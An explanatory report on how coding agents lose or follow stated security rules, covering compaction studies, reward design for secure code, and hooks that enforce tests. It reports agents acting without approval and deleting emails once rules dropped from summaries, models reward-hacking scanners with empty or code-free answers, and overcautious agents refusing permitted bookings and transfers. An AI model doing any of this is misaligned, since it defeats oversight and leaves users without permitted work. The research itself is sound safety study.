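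4. The developer asks for another endpoint that previews an invoice in the browser, and the agent writes it with only the summary to go on.

The summary might read: "Built the invoice download endpoint in invoices.py. All 14 tests pass. Next: remaining billing pages." It is accurate and lets the work continue, but it omits the owner-only rule.

The developer would say that the agent dropped a stated requirement. But for the model, the request for a preview is now the same as one from a developer who never mentioned ownership. In LSCBench, agents in that position usually failed to add an effective owner check. The agent may do better here if it opens the download endpoint and copies the check.

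### Compliance while the rule is still in view

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether the layout of a context file affects how well Claude Code follows it. A rule in CLAUDE.md required the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. In each of 1,650 sessions, the agent did one of five tasks in a TypeScript web project, such as adding a login system or rebuilding a sidebar. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence shows that the agent was following the file.

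| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines | 60.0–67.7% |
| Position of the rule in the file | 61.8–67.7% |
| Number of context files, from one to four | 61.7–68.2% |
| A second file that contradicted the rule | 63.7% without it, 64.1% with it |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favored no effect by a factor of about 10 to 20. For position and number of files, the data rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

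Compliance did change within sessions. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds that it included the comment fell by an average of 5.6%. Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance, so after *k* more functions

$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0 \times 0.944^k$$

An agent that starts at 70% would be at about 57% ten functions later.

McMillan noticed this decline while analyzing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs replication. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but the login task showed no overall decline. The pattern doesn't look much like gradual forgetting. Among sessions in which the agent ever left out the comment, half had their first omission by the fourth function, and agents still included the comment in 55% of the functions after that. Later functions may also differ from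 earlier ones, for example in size, and the study didn't separate such differences from the effect of order.

Each session had a single request and a trivial rule, so the study provides little evidence about a day of back-and-forth work. Violations rose over the 12 requests in Saebo and colleagues' sessions, but many of those sessions included comments arguing against the rule.

### Prohibitions in longer conversations

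*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models in conversations of up to 25 turns. Each model investigated a scripted server fault with simulated tools. Early on, it read a policy file with three formatting requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. The script ended by asking for a long incident report, and a program checked whether the report followed the rules.

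Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for only four of the models. The table shows some of the results, each based on 30 conversations.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60% | 27% | 10% |
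| Qwen 3.5: end with an audit tag | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer while requirements to include something persist, but the data support a narrower claim. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell steadily in two models, fluctuated in a third and held up in Gemma. Compliance with the other prohibitions never fell below 87%, except that Mistral broke the rule on code blocks more often. Qwen often left out the required audit tag from the start.

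The model's earlier replies may explain part of the pattern, because each reply becomes an example for the next, whether it includes the incident number or a forbidden bullet point. Similarly, a coding agent that once omits an owner check leaves an unprotected endpoint in the repository, which it may later copy. The formatting rules stood in for security rules such as "never reveal credentials", but Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether the two kinds of rule fade at the same rate.

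### Restating a rule while breaking it

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found that a model's correct restatement of its constraints is weak evidence that it is following them, so asking a coding agent what the rules are is a weak check for drift. In the study's benchmark, DriftBench, a model writes a research proposal from a brief with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, the user asks for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding another component. After most turns, the researcher asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints.

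The seven models restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy on average, but many of their final proposals departed from it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of a model's proposals broke or stretched at least one constraint the model had correctly restated. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

Claude Opus 4.6 rated about nine in ten of these departures as stretching a constraint rather than violating it. But human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the proposals they checked from conversations with such requests, compared with 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn.

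Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seems to have given the user's latest request more weight than the brief. The share of its proposals that departed from the brief rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second, when the user first asked for changes, and reached 86.8% by the fifth. Forgetting can't explain these results, because the change was sudden, the brief was still in the context, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Having the model review the brief twice during the conversation lowered the rate of departures from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but hardly changed it for Llama.

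These were writing tasks, and a small coding pilot did not reproduce the drift. Flash-Lite broke or stretched a constraint in 19 of 20 coding tasks when it answered once, and in 16 of 20 after repeated requests for changes. The other two models had too few results to interpret, and Kruthof doesn't claim the effect extends to code.

### What agents do once the rule is gone

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed rules. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, worked through simulated operations tasks. In one, the agent had to prepare to return a failing service to an earlier version but wait for the release owner's approval before making the switch. The agent could always finish in an allowed way, and no one tried to mislead it. For four of the tasks, the researchers compared three versions of the context, with 100 runs of each.

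| What the agent could see | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the rules | 0% |
| A summary that omitted the rules | 87% |

Shortening the history did no harm by itself, but when the summary left out the approval rule, the agents made the switch without approval in all 25 runs of the service task.

The 87% figure describes what happens after rules are lost, not how often real summaries lose them. It also comes from four tasks with especially high violation rates. Across all ten tasks in the wider comparison, agents acted without authorization in 62% of runs when the rules were missing, and the rate for granting someone a privileged role was only 20%. Even when the rules were visible, agents in a separate set of six tasks broke them in 9.3% of the runs where the forbidden action was possible.

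In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let models write the summaries. Seven models did nine simulated tasks, each ending in one action, such as sending an email, making a purchase or running a database command. Each task had a rule against the action the user would later request. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, the models took the forbidden action in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule.

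Chen had three language-model judges check 81 of the summaries, and by majority vote they found that only 18 still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs whose summaries kept it and in 40% of the other 63.

Compaction raised violations of a company's own rules, such as a spending limit or an approved cloud region, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of widely shared norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models follow such norms without instructions. The rule about which tables the invoice endpoint's database account may read is closer to a company rule, because a model that has lost it is unlikely to guess it.

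Violations depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the one that acted on it. Agents that continued from a summary by GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7–13% of runs, whichever model they used. GLM-5.1 itself broke it in 53% of runs when it continued from a summary by DeepSeek V4 Flash. A harness that uses a cheaper model for summaries could therefore weaken compliance even if the main model is reliable.

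A summary can also misstate the task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In one session, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam.

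### How often summaries lose rules

Estimates of how many rules survive compaction range from 17% to 81%. In the table, each figure is for a single compaction.

| Study | What the model summarized | Who wrote the summary | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Long conversations with an inserted rule | Mostly small open models | 17% on average |
| Chen | Short simulated office and operations sessions | Several models, with a tight word limit | 22% |
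| Wang and colleagues | Coding sessions with rules from GitHub issues | Mostly small open models | At most 28.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Context files from GitHub | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% |
| Salle and colleagues | Attempts to rebuild an existing program | Three frontier models | About 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | Real users' coding sessions | Claude Code | 81% |

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Sonnet 4.6 compress 20 real context files to half their length with Claude Code's compaction command, then repeat the process on the output, for five rounds in total. After the first round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after the fifth, 10% did. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 kept slightly fewer of the rules than Sonnet in the first round.

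This test was severe because five halvings leave about 3% of the original text, and the researchers cut off any output that exceeded the limit before counting the rules. In a larger sample, keeping the first half of a file preserved 50% of the rules, so the model's summary was barely better than cutting the file in two. Harnesses also don't necessarily compact context files this way. OpenCode, for example, puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt, which it keeps during compaction. The experiment measured which rules remained in the text, and no agent coded with the compressed files.

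Salle and colleagues provide the most realistic evidence. They ran frontier models in OpenCode on tasks that take hours, including reproducing machine learning papers and rebuilding command-line programs without seeing their source code. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing papers when compaction came early. The term "compaction-friendly" in the paper's title refers to these scores. The agents could usually carry on after compaction because their work was saved in files that they could reread.

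The rules fared worse. The program task had three, which appeared only in the first message: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a rule could not reappear once a summary had omitted it.

Salle and colleagues also found that compaction removes many rules. Their findings differ from those of the other studies on how many, and several differences between the studies help explain why.

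In the program task, the number of rules omitted from summaries varied by model. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, and none omitted all three. The average was 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex often compacted more times per run, which makes its average look worse, but each GPT model's first summaries also omitted more than one rule on average. The low figures from Wang and colleagues come mostly from smaller open models.

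Asking for the rules in the summary prompt isn't enough to preserve them. OpenCode's prompt included a request for constraints "that should persist", and Zerhoudi and colleagues asked for every safety rule word for word. The summary's length limit seems to matter more. When Chen cut it from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of rules survived in one set of 10,000-token conversations, and that fewer survived as the conversations approached 100,000 tokens. Context size can't explain the differences between studies, though, because Salle and colleagues compacted much longer contexts and lost fewer rules. Coherence may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues built many of their contexts by joining unrelated conversations, so a rule from the beginning could easily look out of date. But their coding sessions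 weren't built this way and also lost most of their rules.

Compaction can drop some kinds of requirements more often than others. In 44 real Claude Code sessions, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had stated before the conversation was compacted into a summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the constraints that described a feature to build, 35.9% of those about how the agent should work, and 36.8% of those about what it should leave alone. Once the agent has built a feature, the code records the requirement, but an instruction such as "don't change the admin account" may exist only in the conversation.

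By this reasoning, the owner-only rule is partly protected, because the agent can reread the check in the download endpoint's code. But that code doesn't show that the rule also applies to endpoints the developer hasn't requested yet.

It is less clear how much these losses affect real coding. Some agents in the program task broke the rules against copying or using the internet, but they started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead lead to its loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it. They didn't measure what happened after Claude Code lost a real user's instruction. The evidence that lost rules lead to violations comes from the simulated office and operations tasks.

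### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest protection is to state a rule somewhere the harness doesn't compact. When Chen put company rules in a system message that survived compaction, violations didn't increase, whereas they rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user's message.

A harness can also store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. This method, which Chen calls pinning, brought violations back to zero for all seven models and used about 47 tokens per rule. In another test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed. Wang and colleagues built a similar tool that picks out the user's constraints automatically, and more than 90% of those constraints survived.

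Automatic methods can preserve only the rules they recognize. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini identified every safety rule written as a command but only 62% of those written as statements of fact. So it might save "Never show an invoice to anyone but its owner" but overlook "Invoices are private to the customer".

Restoring a rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule during the session. In the email experiment, the user's first message after compaction restated the instruction to wait, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

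## Training models to write code that is both working and secure

Training can teach a model secure defaults, such as adding an owner check to any endpoint that serves private records, and it can separately teach the model to follow whatever requirements the developer states. A model with good defaults would probably add the owner check to the invoice endpoint unasked, but its defaults could not include requirements specific to the company, such as which database to use or that support staff may read invoices too.

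If the training prompts never state a security requirement and the reward always favors the same safeguards, a model can learn to add those safeguards by default, but it gets no training in following stated requirements. To teach that, the prompts have to state requirements that vary from task to task, and the reward has to depend on whether the model met them.

### What feature tests reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and for code it is often the share of feature tests the attempt passes.

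One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. If *G* attempts earn rewards *R*₁ to *R_G*, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes the invoice endpoint eight times, four with an owner check and four without. All eight versions pass the feature tests, so every reward is 1. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about owner checks. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes this as a general problem with rules that don't affect whether a task succeeds.

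Feature tests can also favor the admin connection, because they can fail when code lacks a permission it needs but not when it has extra ones. Training on these tests then makes the model more likely to take that shortcut.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how different rewards affect security. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on two sets of Python tasks. SafeSQL contains database tasks with a risk of SQL injection, and SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of weakness. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Secure" means that the researchers' own static analyzer found no flaw, whether or not the program worked.

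| Reward | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both | SecCodePLT+: works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Feature tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Analyzer only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

On SafeSQL, training on feature tests alone nearly eliminated secure code, probably because inserting user input directly into a query is an easy way to pass the tests. On SecCodePLT+, the share of secure code fell only slightly, and the joint pass rate rose because many more programs worked. So training on feature tests alone doesn't always lead models to write insecure code, but it does nothing to prevent it.

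### Adding a security score

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, add a security score to the reward:

$$R = 0.6 \times \text{functional score} + 0.4 \times \text{security score}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the security score falls when Bandit raises alerts. Here are two invented programs, with the share of tests passed as the functional score:

| Program | Functional score | Security score | Reward |
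|---|---|---|---|
| Works fully, has a flaw | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Passes 70% of tests, has no alerts | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

With feature tests alone, the first program would score higher, 1.0 to 0.7. The combined reward reverses the order, so training would favor a program that fails three in ten feature tests. With these weights, raising the security score by 0.5 makes up for failing a third of the feature tests, which many developers would consider a bad trade.

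The functional score in SecureCodeRL actually gives broken programs more credit. A program gets 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. The second program therefore has a functional score of 0.88 and a reward of 0.93. A program that prints a wrong answer and triggers no alerts gets a reward of 0.76, more than a fully working program with a security score below 0.4. Sijwali and Saha included the intermediate steps because their model solved so few problems that a pass-or-fail reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

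Their pilot provides no evidence about security. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on programming contest problems and tested each version on 20 of them. Bandit raised no alerts on any output, so every program had a security score of 1.0 and the security term made no difference. Contest programs mostly read input and print an answer, which leaves little opportunity for the flaws Bandit detects. The best version passed at least one test on only one of the 20 problems.

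The results from Yao and colleagues are much stronger evidence that a combined reward can work, at least as measured by their own analyzer. They also found that the reward needs to include functionality. In early experiments that rewarded security alone, the model learned to produce empty files or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

A single score for a whole program also doesn't show which lines were responsible for it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) addresses this by having a second model mark the parts of the code that implement a safeguard, then giving those parts extra reward.

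### Earlier training on secure examples

Before these methods, researchers mostly trained models on examples of secure code. SVEN (2023) learns a numerical prefix that goes before the prompt and steers the model toward secure code. SafeCoder (2024) trains the model itself on 465 security examples covering 23 types of weakness, along with general instructions. Both papers reported large security gains, measured mainly with CodeQL.

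Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, retested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, which rewrites prompts. They found that static analyzers had overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37–60% of the outputs rated secure didn't work. Under their strict standard, code counted as secure and working only if two analyzers, a language-model judge and the tests all agreed.

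The auditors also changed the comments around each task, and only 3–17% of the outputs were then both secure and working. One change turned advice such as "validate inputs" into "disable input validation". A model that then leaves out validation is no longer writing secure code by default, but it is doing what the comment said. The audit counts this as a failure, so it measures models' default behavior but also penalizes them for following instructions.

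ProSec, another method from 2024, uses preference training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs to teach the model to prefer the repaired ones. The evidence on whether security training harms functionality is mixed. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) applied ProSec and SafeCoder to the same 14-billion-parameter model and tested both on CWEval, a benchmark that runs functional and security tests. On its Python tasks, the joint pass rate rose from 48% to 56% with ProSec but fell to 20% with SafeCoder. In a test for excessive caution, SafeCoder also reduced the share of harmless questions the model answered from 86.8% to 23.2%.

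### How SecCoderX keeps programs working

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, take a different approach with a method called SecCoderX. It uses a trained model to assess security and doesn't run any feature tests. They built it in three stages:

1. **Tasks.** Public datasets contain many vulnerable pieces of code but not the requests that produced them. For each piece, a language model suggested projects where such code might appear, then wrote coding requests likely to lead to the same weakness. This produced 24,000 requests covering 24 types of weakness and five languages.
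2. **Judge.** An 8-billion-parameter model learned to detect vulnerabilities, first from GPT-4.1's written analyses and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. It is told which weakness each request was designed to provoke, so it has to check for only one.
3. **Training.** The coding model answers the requests. Its reward depends on the judge's verdict and on how closely the new program resembles what the model would have written before training.

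The judge had an average F1 score of 67.9 out of 100 on four test sets, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3. It flagged 81% of the vulnerable code, but about four in ten of the samples it flagged were not vulnerable, so the security part of the reward contains many errors.

The full reward is

$$r = f + v + \ell + v\,\ell\,(1 + a)$$

The parts are as follows:

- *f* is 1 if the answer is formatted as a code block.
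- *v* is 2 if the judge finds the code secure and 0 otherwise.
- *ℓ* compares the length of the program with the model's original answer. It is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30–50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
- *a* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the structure of the two programs is, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

Three invented attempts, all correctly formatted, show how the parts work together:

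| Attempt | *v* | *ℓ* | *a* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original insecure program, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A secure version with a similar structure | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| A nearly empty file | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The last term of the formula gives a secure program a large bonus if it is close to its original length, and a large penalty if most of the code is gone. Without that term, the nearly empty file would still score 1. But resemblance to the original is only a rough substitute for testing. If the original program didn't work, the reward still favors staying close to it.

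The table shows results for three models, in percent. The effective safety rate is the average functional score when every insecure program counts as zero, so it resembles the joint pass rate but gives partial credit. HumanEval+ is a set of general programming exercises.

| Model | Secure | Effective safety rate | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0 → 49.0 | 20.0 → 21.9 | 26.0 → 28.3 |
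| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6 → 55.4 | 28.4 → 31.9 | 75.0 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 → 54.0 | 32.5 → 35.8 | 79.9 → 82.7 |

SecCoderX made all three models somewhat more secure without making them worse at general coding. In the same comparison, SafeCoder and ProSec lowered the effective safety rate of every model. The SecCoderX paper reports an improvement of about 10% relative to the starting rate, which is only 2 to 3.5 percentage points.

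The first two columns average results from two benchmarks. CWEval runs feature tests to check whether programs work, while the other benchmark uses a language model to judge this. The gains are less consistent on CWEval, where the effective safety rate rose by 3.9 points for the 3B model and 1.4 for the 7B model but fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama.

Wu, Du and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the judge's verdict, the share of secure programs fell by 6 points, almost to its starting level. Without the structure term, functionality fell by 5.6 points but security rose by 2, and the effective safety rate was half a point higher than with the full reward. The structure term therefore preserved functionality but reduced security somewhat, with no overall gain.

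SecCoderX trains models to write secure code by default. Its requests are designed to provoke a flaw but don't state a security rule, so earning the reward never depends on following a stated requirement.

### When the reward becomes a target

A scanner or judge that misses some flaws is a bigger problem when it supplies the training reward than when it only measures results. Suppose a scanner flags one dangerous way of running a system command but not another. A model in training will sometimes write the second, and because that version earns the full reward, it becomes more common. This can happen even if the model has no information about the scanner. As training continues, the scanner flags fewer flaws, but the programs may be no safer.

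*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, published in October 2026, tests this directly and proposes an alternative called FALCON. FALCON looks for a counterexample, a specific input that makes the program do something unsafe:

1. A language model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the new code with malicious input. It doesn't say what the correct result would be.
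2. Automatic checks discard probes that fake an attack, for example by printing a planted secret themselves instead of getting the program to leak it.
3. A sandbox runs the remaining probes and records what the program does.
4. A verifier looks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules for signs of a successful attack. A language model judges the cases that remain unclear.

The first experiment involved no training. GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to CWEval tasks and revised them over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. The table compares the gain measured by each kind of feedback with the gain in the joint pass rate on hidden tests.

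| Feedback | Reported security gain | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model judging the source code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| Language model writing full security tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The judge measured a substantial improvement that the hidden tests didn't confirm. The gain measured by CodeQL wasn't overstated, but CodeQL found too few problems to help much.

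The second experiment trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on the SecCodePLT+ tasks with each of six security rewards. Feature tests carried half the weight in every reward. One security reward was the static analyzer built by Yao and colleagues. Another came from *SecCodePRM* (2026), a learned model that assesses code step by step as it is written. The table shows the joint pass rate on held-out tasks, measured by tests that no reward used.

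| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Static analyzer and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The reward each model was trained on rose steadily. But when the 3B model was trained with the analyzer alone or with SecCodePRM alone, its score on the held-out tests eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Combining those two rewards didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did.

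These results complicate an earlier finding by Yao and colleagues that their analyzer worked much better than security tests as a training reward. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model reached a joint rate of 61.6% when trained with the analyzer and 31.7% when trained with the tests. However, they measured security with the same analyzer, which favored the model trained to satisfy it.

FALCON also has limits as a reward. Writing new probes throughout training would be expensive, so the researchers wrote one set in advance and reused it. They acknowledge that a model might learn to defend against only those attacks. A program also gets the full security reward if no probe reveals a problem, even when every probe was discarded. FALCON's own developers made the comparison, and the held-out tasks come from the same dataset as the training tasks.

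Using FALCON as a reward teaches a model default practices, not how to follow the requirements stated in a task. The full verifier could assess some stated requirements, because the language model in its last step also reads the task description. Training omits that step to avoid penalizing correct code, so only the crash check and the 21 fixed rules can lower the reward.

### Reasoning about security rules

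Liu and colleagues' method, PurpCode, teaches a model to recall relevant security rules before it writes code. In the first stage, they give the model the rules that apply to a task, such as loading YAML files with the safe loader, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. They then train it on the answers that pass automatic checks. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, and a static analyzer called CodeGuru checks the code.

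During that second stage, the model learned to avoid writing code, because an answer without code always counted as secure. The researchers then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code. Vulnerable code received no reward, and a refusal without code received 0.8 because the model also has to turn down malicious requests.

PurpCode's gains were much larger where a scanner measured them. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of secure code on CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL, rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On CWEval's Python tasks, the joint pass rate rose only from 48% to 52%. That 4-point gain may be a single task, since every score reported for those tasks is a multiple of 4. One would expect this contrast if the model had learned to satisfy scanners better than to write secure software. But CWEval also requires the code to work, and the sample is too small to settle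 the question.

PurpCode also teaches defaults, because its rules come from training and not from the developer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a function that sends email and adds "Ensure security measures are not considered", and the model declines to write code that deliberately leaves out security. Many people would welcome that refusal, but it means the default overrides the developer's instruction. A model trained this way might also resist a legitimate instruction, such as the rule in Saebo and colleagues' study to send raw records under a valid data agreement.

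### Training on stated requirements

Some developers of coding models now train them on stated constraints, partly because learning to code doesn't by itself teach a model to follow instructions. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two such models, reports that reinforcement learning tends to make a model stop following system-prompt rules unless it is also trained to follow them. Without that training, more than half of the agent tasks earned zero reward because the model broke a system-prompt rule before its code was assessed.

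The Laguna developers had a generator write extra requirements for each coding task and add them to the system prompt. They then trained the model on sessions that solved the task and met the requirements. A separate judge split each system prompt into individual requirements and scored whether the session met each one. Because the requirements are written down and vary from task to task, this kind of training can teach a model to follow the requirements it is given.

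*OPRD* (2026) similarly follows its coding stage with training on user constraints, feedback and reminders. *Rufus-Air* (2026) adds reinforcement learning on instructions with two to six constraints each. Some of its training conversations include a system prompt that the model must keep following even when the user challenges it. Five of the six scores reported for this stage improved, one from 31.1 to 55.8, and the sixth fell slightly. These results show that models can get better at following varied written instructions, but not that they will keep a security requirement in a large codebase.

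Another approach is to penalize particular actions. Li and Shi keep the reward for completing the task, subtract points when a program detects a forbidden action, and add points when the agent takes the required step instead. On terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way took 0.66 destructive actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 when trained on task success alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop didn't come from doing less. However, it completed only about one task in ten under either method, so the result may not carry over to agents that usually succeed.

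Agents trained with only a penalty learned to do nothing, which avoids every violation. Li and Shi therefore advise penalizing specific bad actions and never the absence of good ones. This advice suits a rule such as "don't connect as admin" better than one such as "add an owner check", which code breaks by leaving something out. Their experiments also used a small, fixed set of rules. An agent could learn these as habits, so the results don't show that it would follow a new rule in a prompt.

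*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains agents that send payments, make travel bookings and write emails. It uses preference training, with calls that a policy checker blocked as the examples to avoid. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the share of runs that broke the policy fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but its task-completion score also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

An 8-billion-parameter model became too cautious, and in one test it stopped booking hotels and creating calendar events even when the policy allowed them. On tasks held out of training, its permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The model had partly learned to avoid certain tools instead of distinguishing allowed uses from forbidden ones. A coding agent that learned the same avoidance might comply with the invoice database rule by refusing to change database permissions at all.

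The closest evidence on obedience in software development comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 ask for a change to a real repository. The instructions spell out edge cases, output formats, restrictions and what must stay the same, and each requirement has at least one hidden check. For these repository tasks, the reward is

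$$R = \begin{cases} \text{share of requested checks passed} & \text{if all existing behavior still works} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks gets a reward of 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks a single existing behavior gets 0. This keeps the model from trading old behavior for new features, whereas SecureCodeRL's formula lets it trade function for security.

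The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, it solved 43.4% of the tasks, up from 31.0%. Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the checks for the requested behavior. Mehta and colleagues compared sessions from before and after training and found that a recurring problem in the earlier sessions was that the agent dropped a requirement. The trained model implemented the whole specification on the same tasks.

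This suggests that training can make agents miss fewer stated requirements, but it doesn't show how many fewer. The researchers read sessions only from tasks that the model solved after training but not before, and to solve those it must have met every tested requirement. The benchmark scores don't distinguish following requirements from coding skill, and the study doesn't measure security requirements separately. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and so has an interest in showing their value.

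The same design could work for security rules, but the way the reward counts them would matter. Suppose the invoice task had nine checks for features and three for the stated security rules. With partial credit, an agent that built every feature and ignored all three rules would score 0.75. If the security checks worked like the checks on existing behavior, the same agent would score zero.

Neither version would reward an agent for stopping when a rule makes the task impossible. An agent that reports it can't create the restricted database account would score no better than one that failed for any other reason. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the agents in their study refused to withdraw banned contributions even after reading the ban. They propose training that counts a justified refusal as a success, but haven't tested it.

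## Enforcing requirements with checks outside the model

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes miss a stated requirement. Developers can guard against this with a program that checks the agent's work and blocks any that fails. The agent may still write insecure code at first, but the check keeps that code from reaching customers.

### From a sentence to a blocked change

The first rule for the invoice endpoint is "Only the owner of an invoice may read it." To test it, the developer needs a concrete case, such as two customers and one invoice. Here is a simplified test:

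```python
def test_only_owner_can_download():
    alice, bob = new_customer(), new_customer()
    invoice = new_invoice(owner=alice, filename="a.txt", text="ALICE-ONLY")
    url = f"/invoices/{invoice.id}/download?file=a.txt"

    assert "ALICE-ONLY" in get(url, logged_in_as=alice).text
    assert "ALICE-ONLY" not in get(url, logged_in_as=bob).text
```

The first assertion keeps a broken endpoint from passing the test. The second passes whether the endpoint returns "forbidden" or "not found" to Bob. The quick version of the endpoint fails because it sends Bob the file.

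The test also has to run whether or not the agent chooses to run it. One way to ensure this is a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop. *YUL* (2026) distinguishes hooks from prompting because hooks are part of the loop and don't depend on the model's judgment. In Claude Code, a hook can run the test whenever the agent is about to stop. If the test fails, the harness sends the error to the model, and the agent keeps working.

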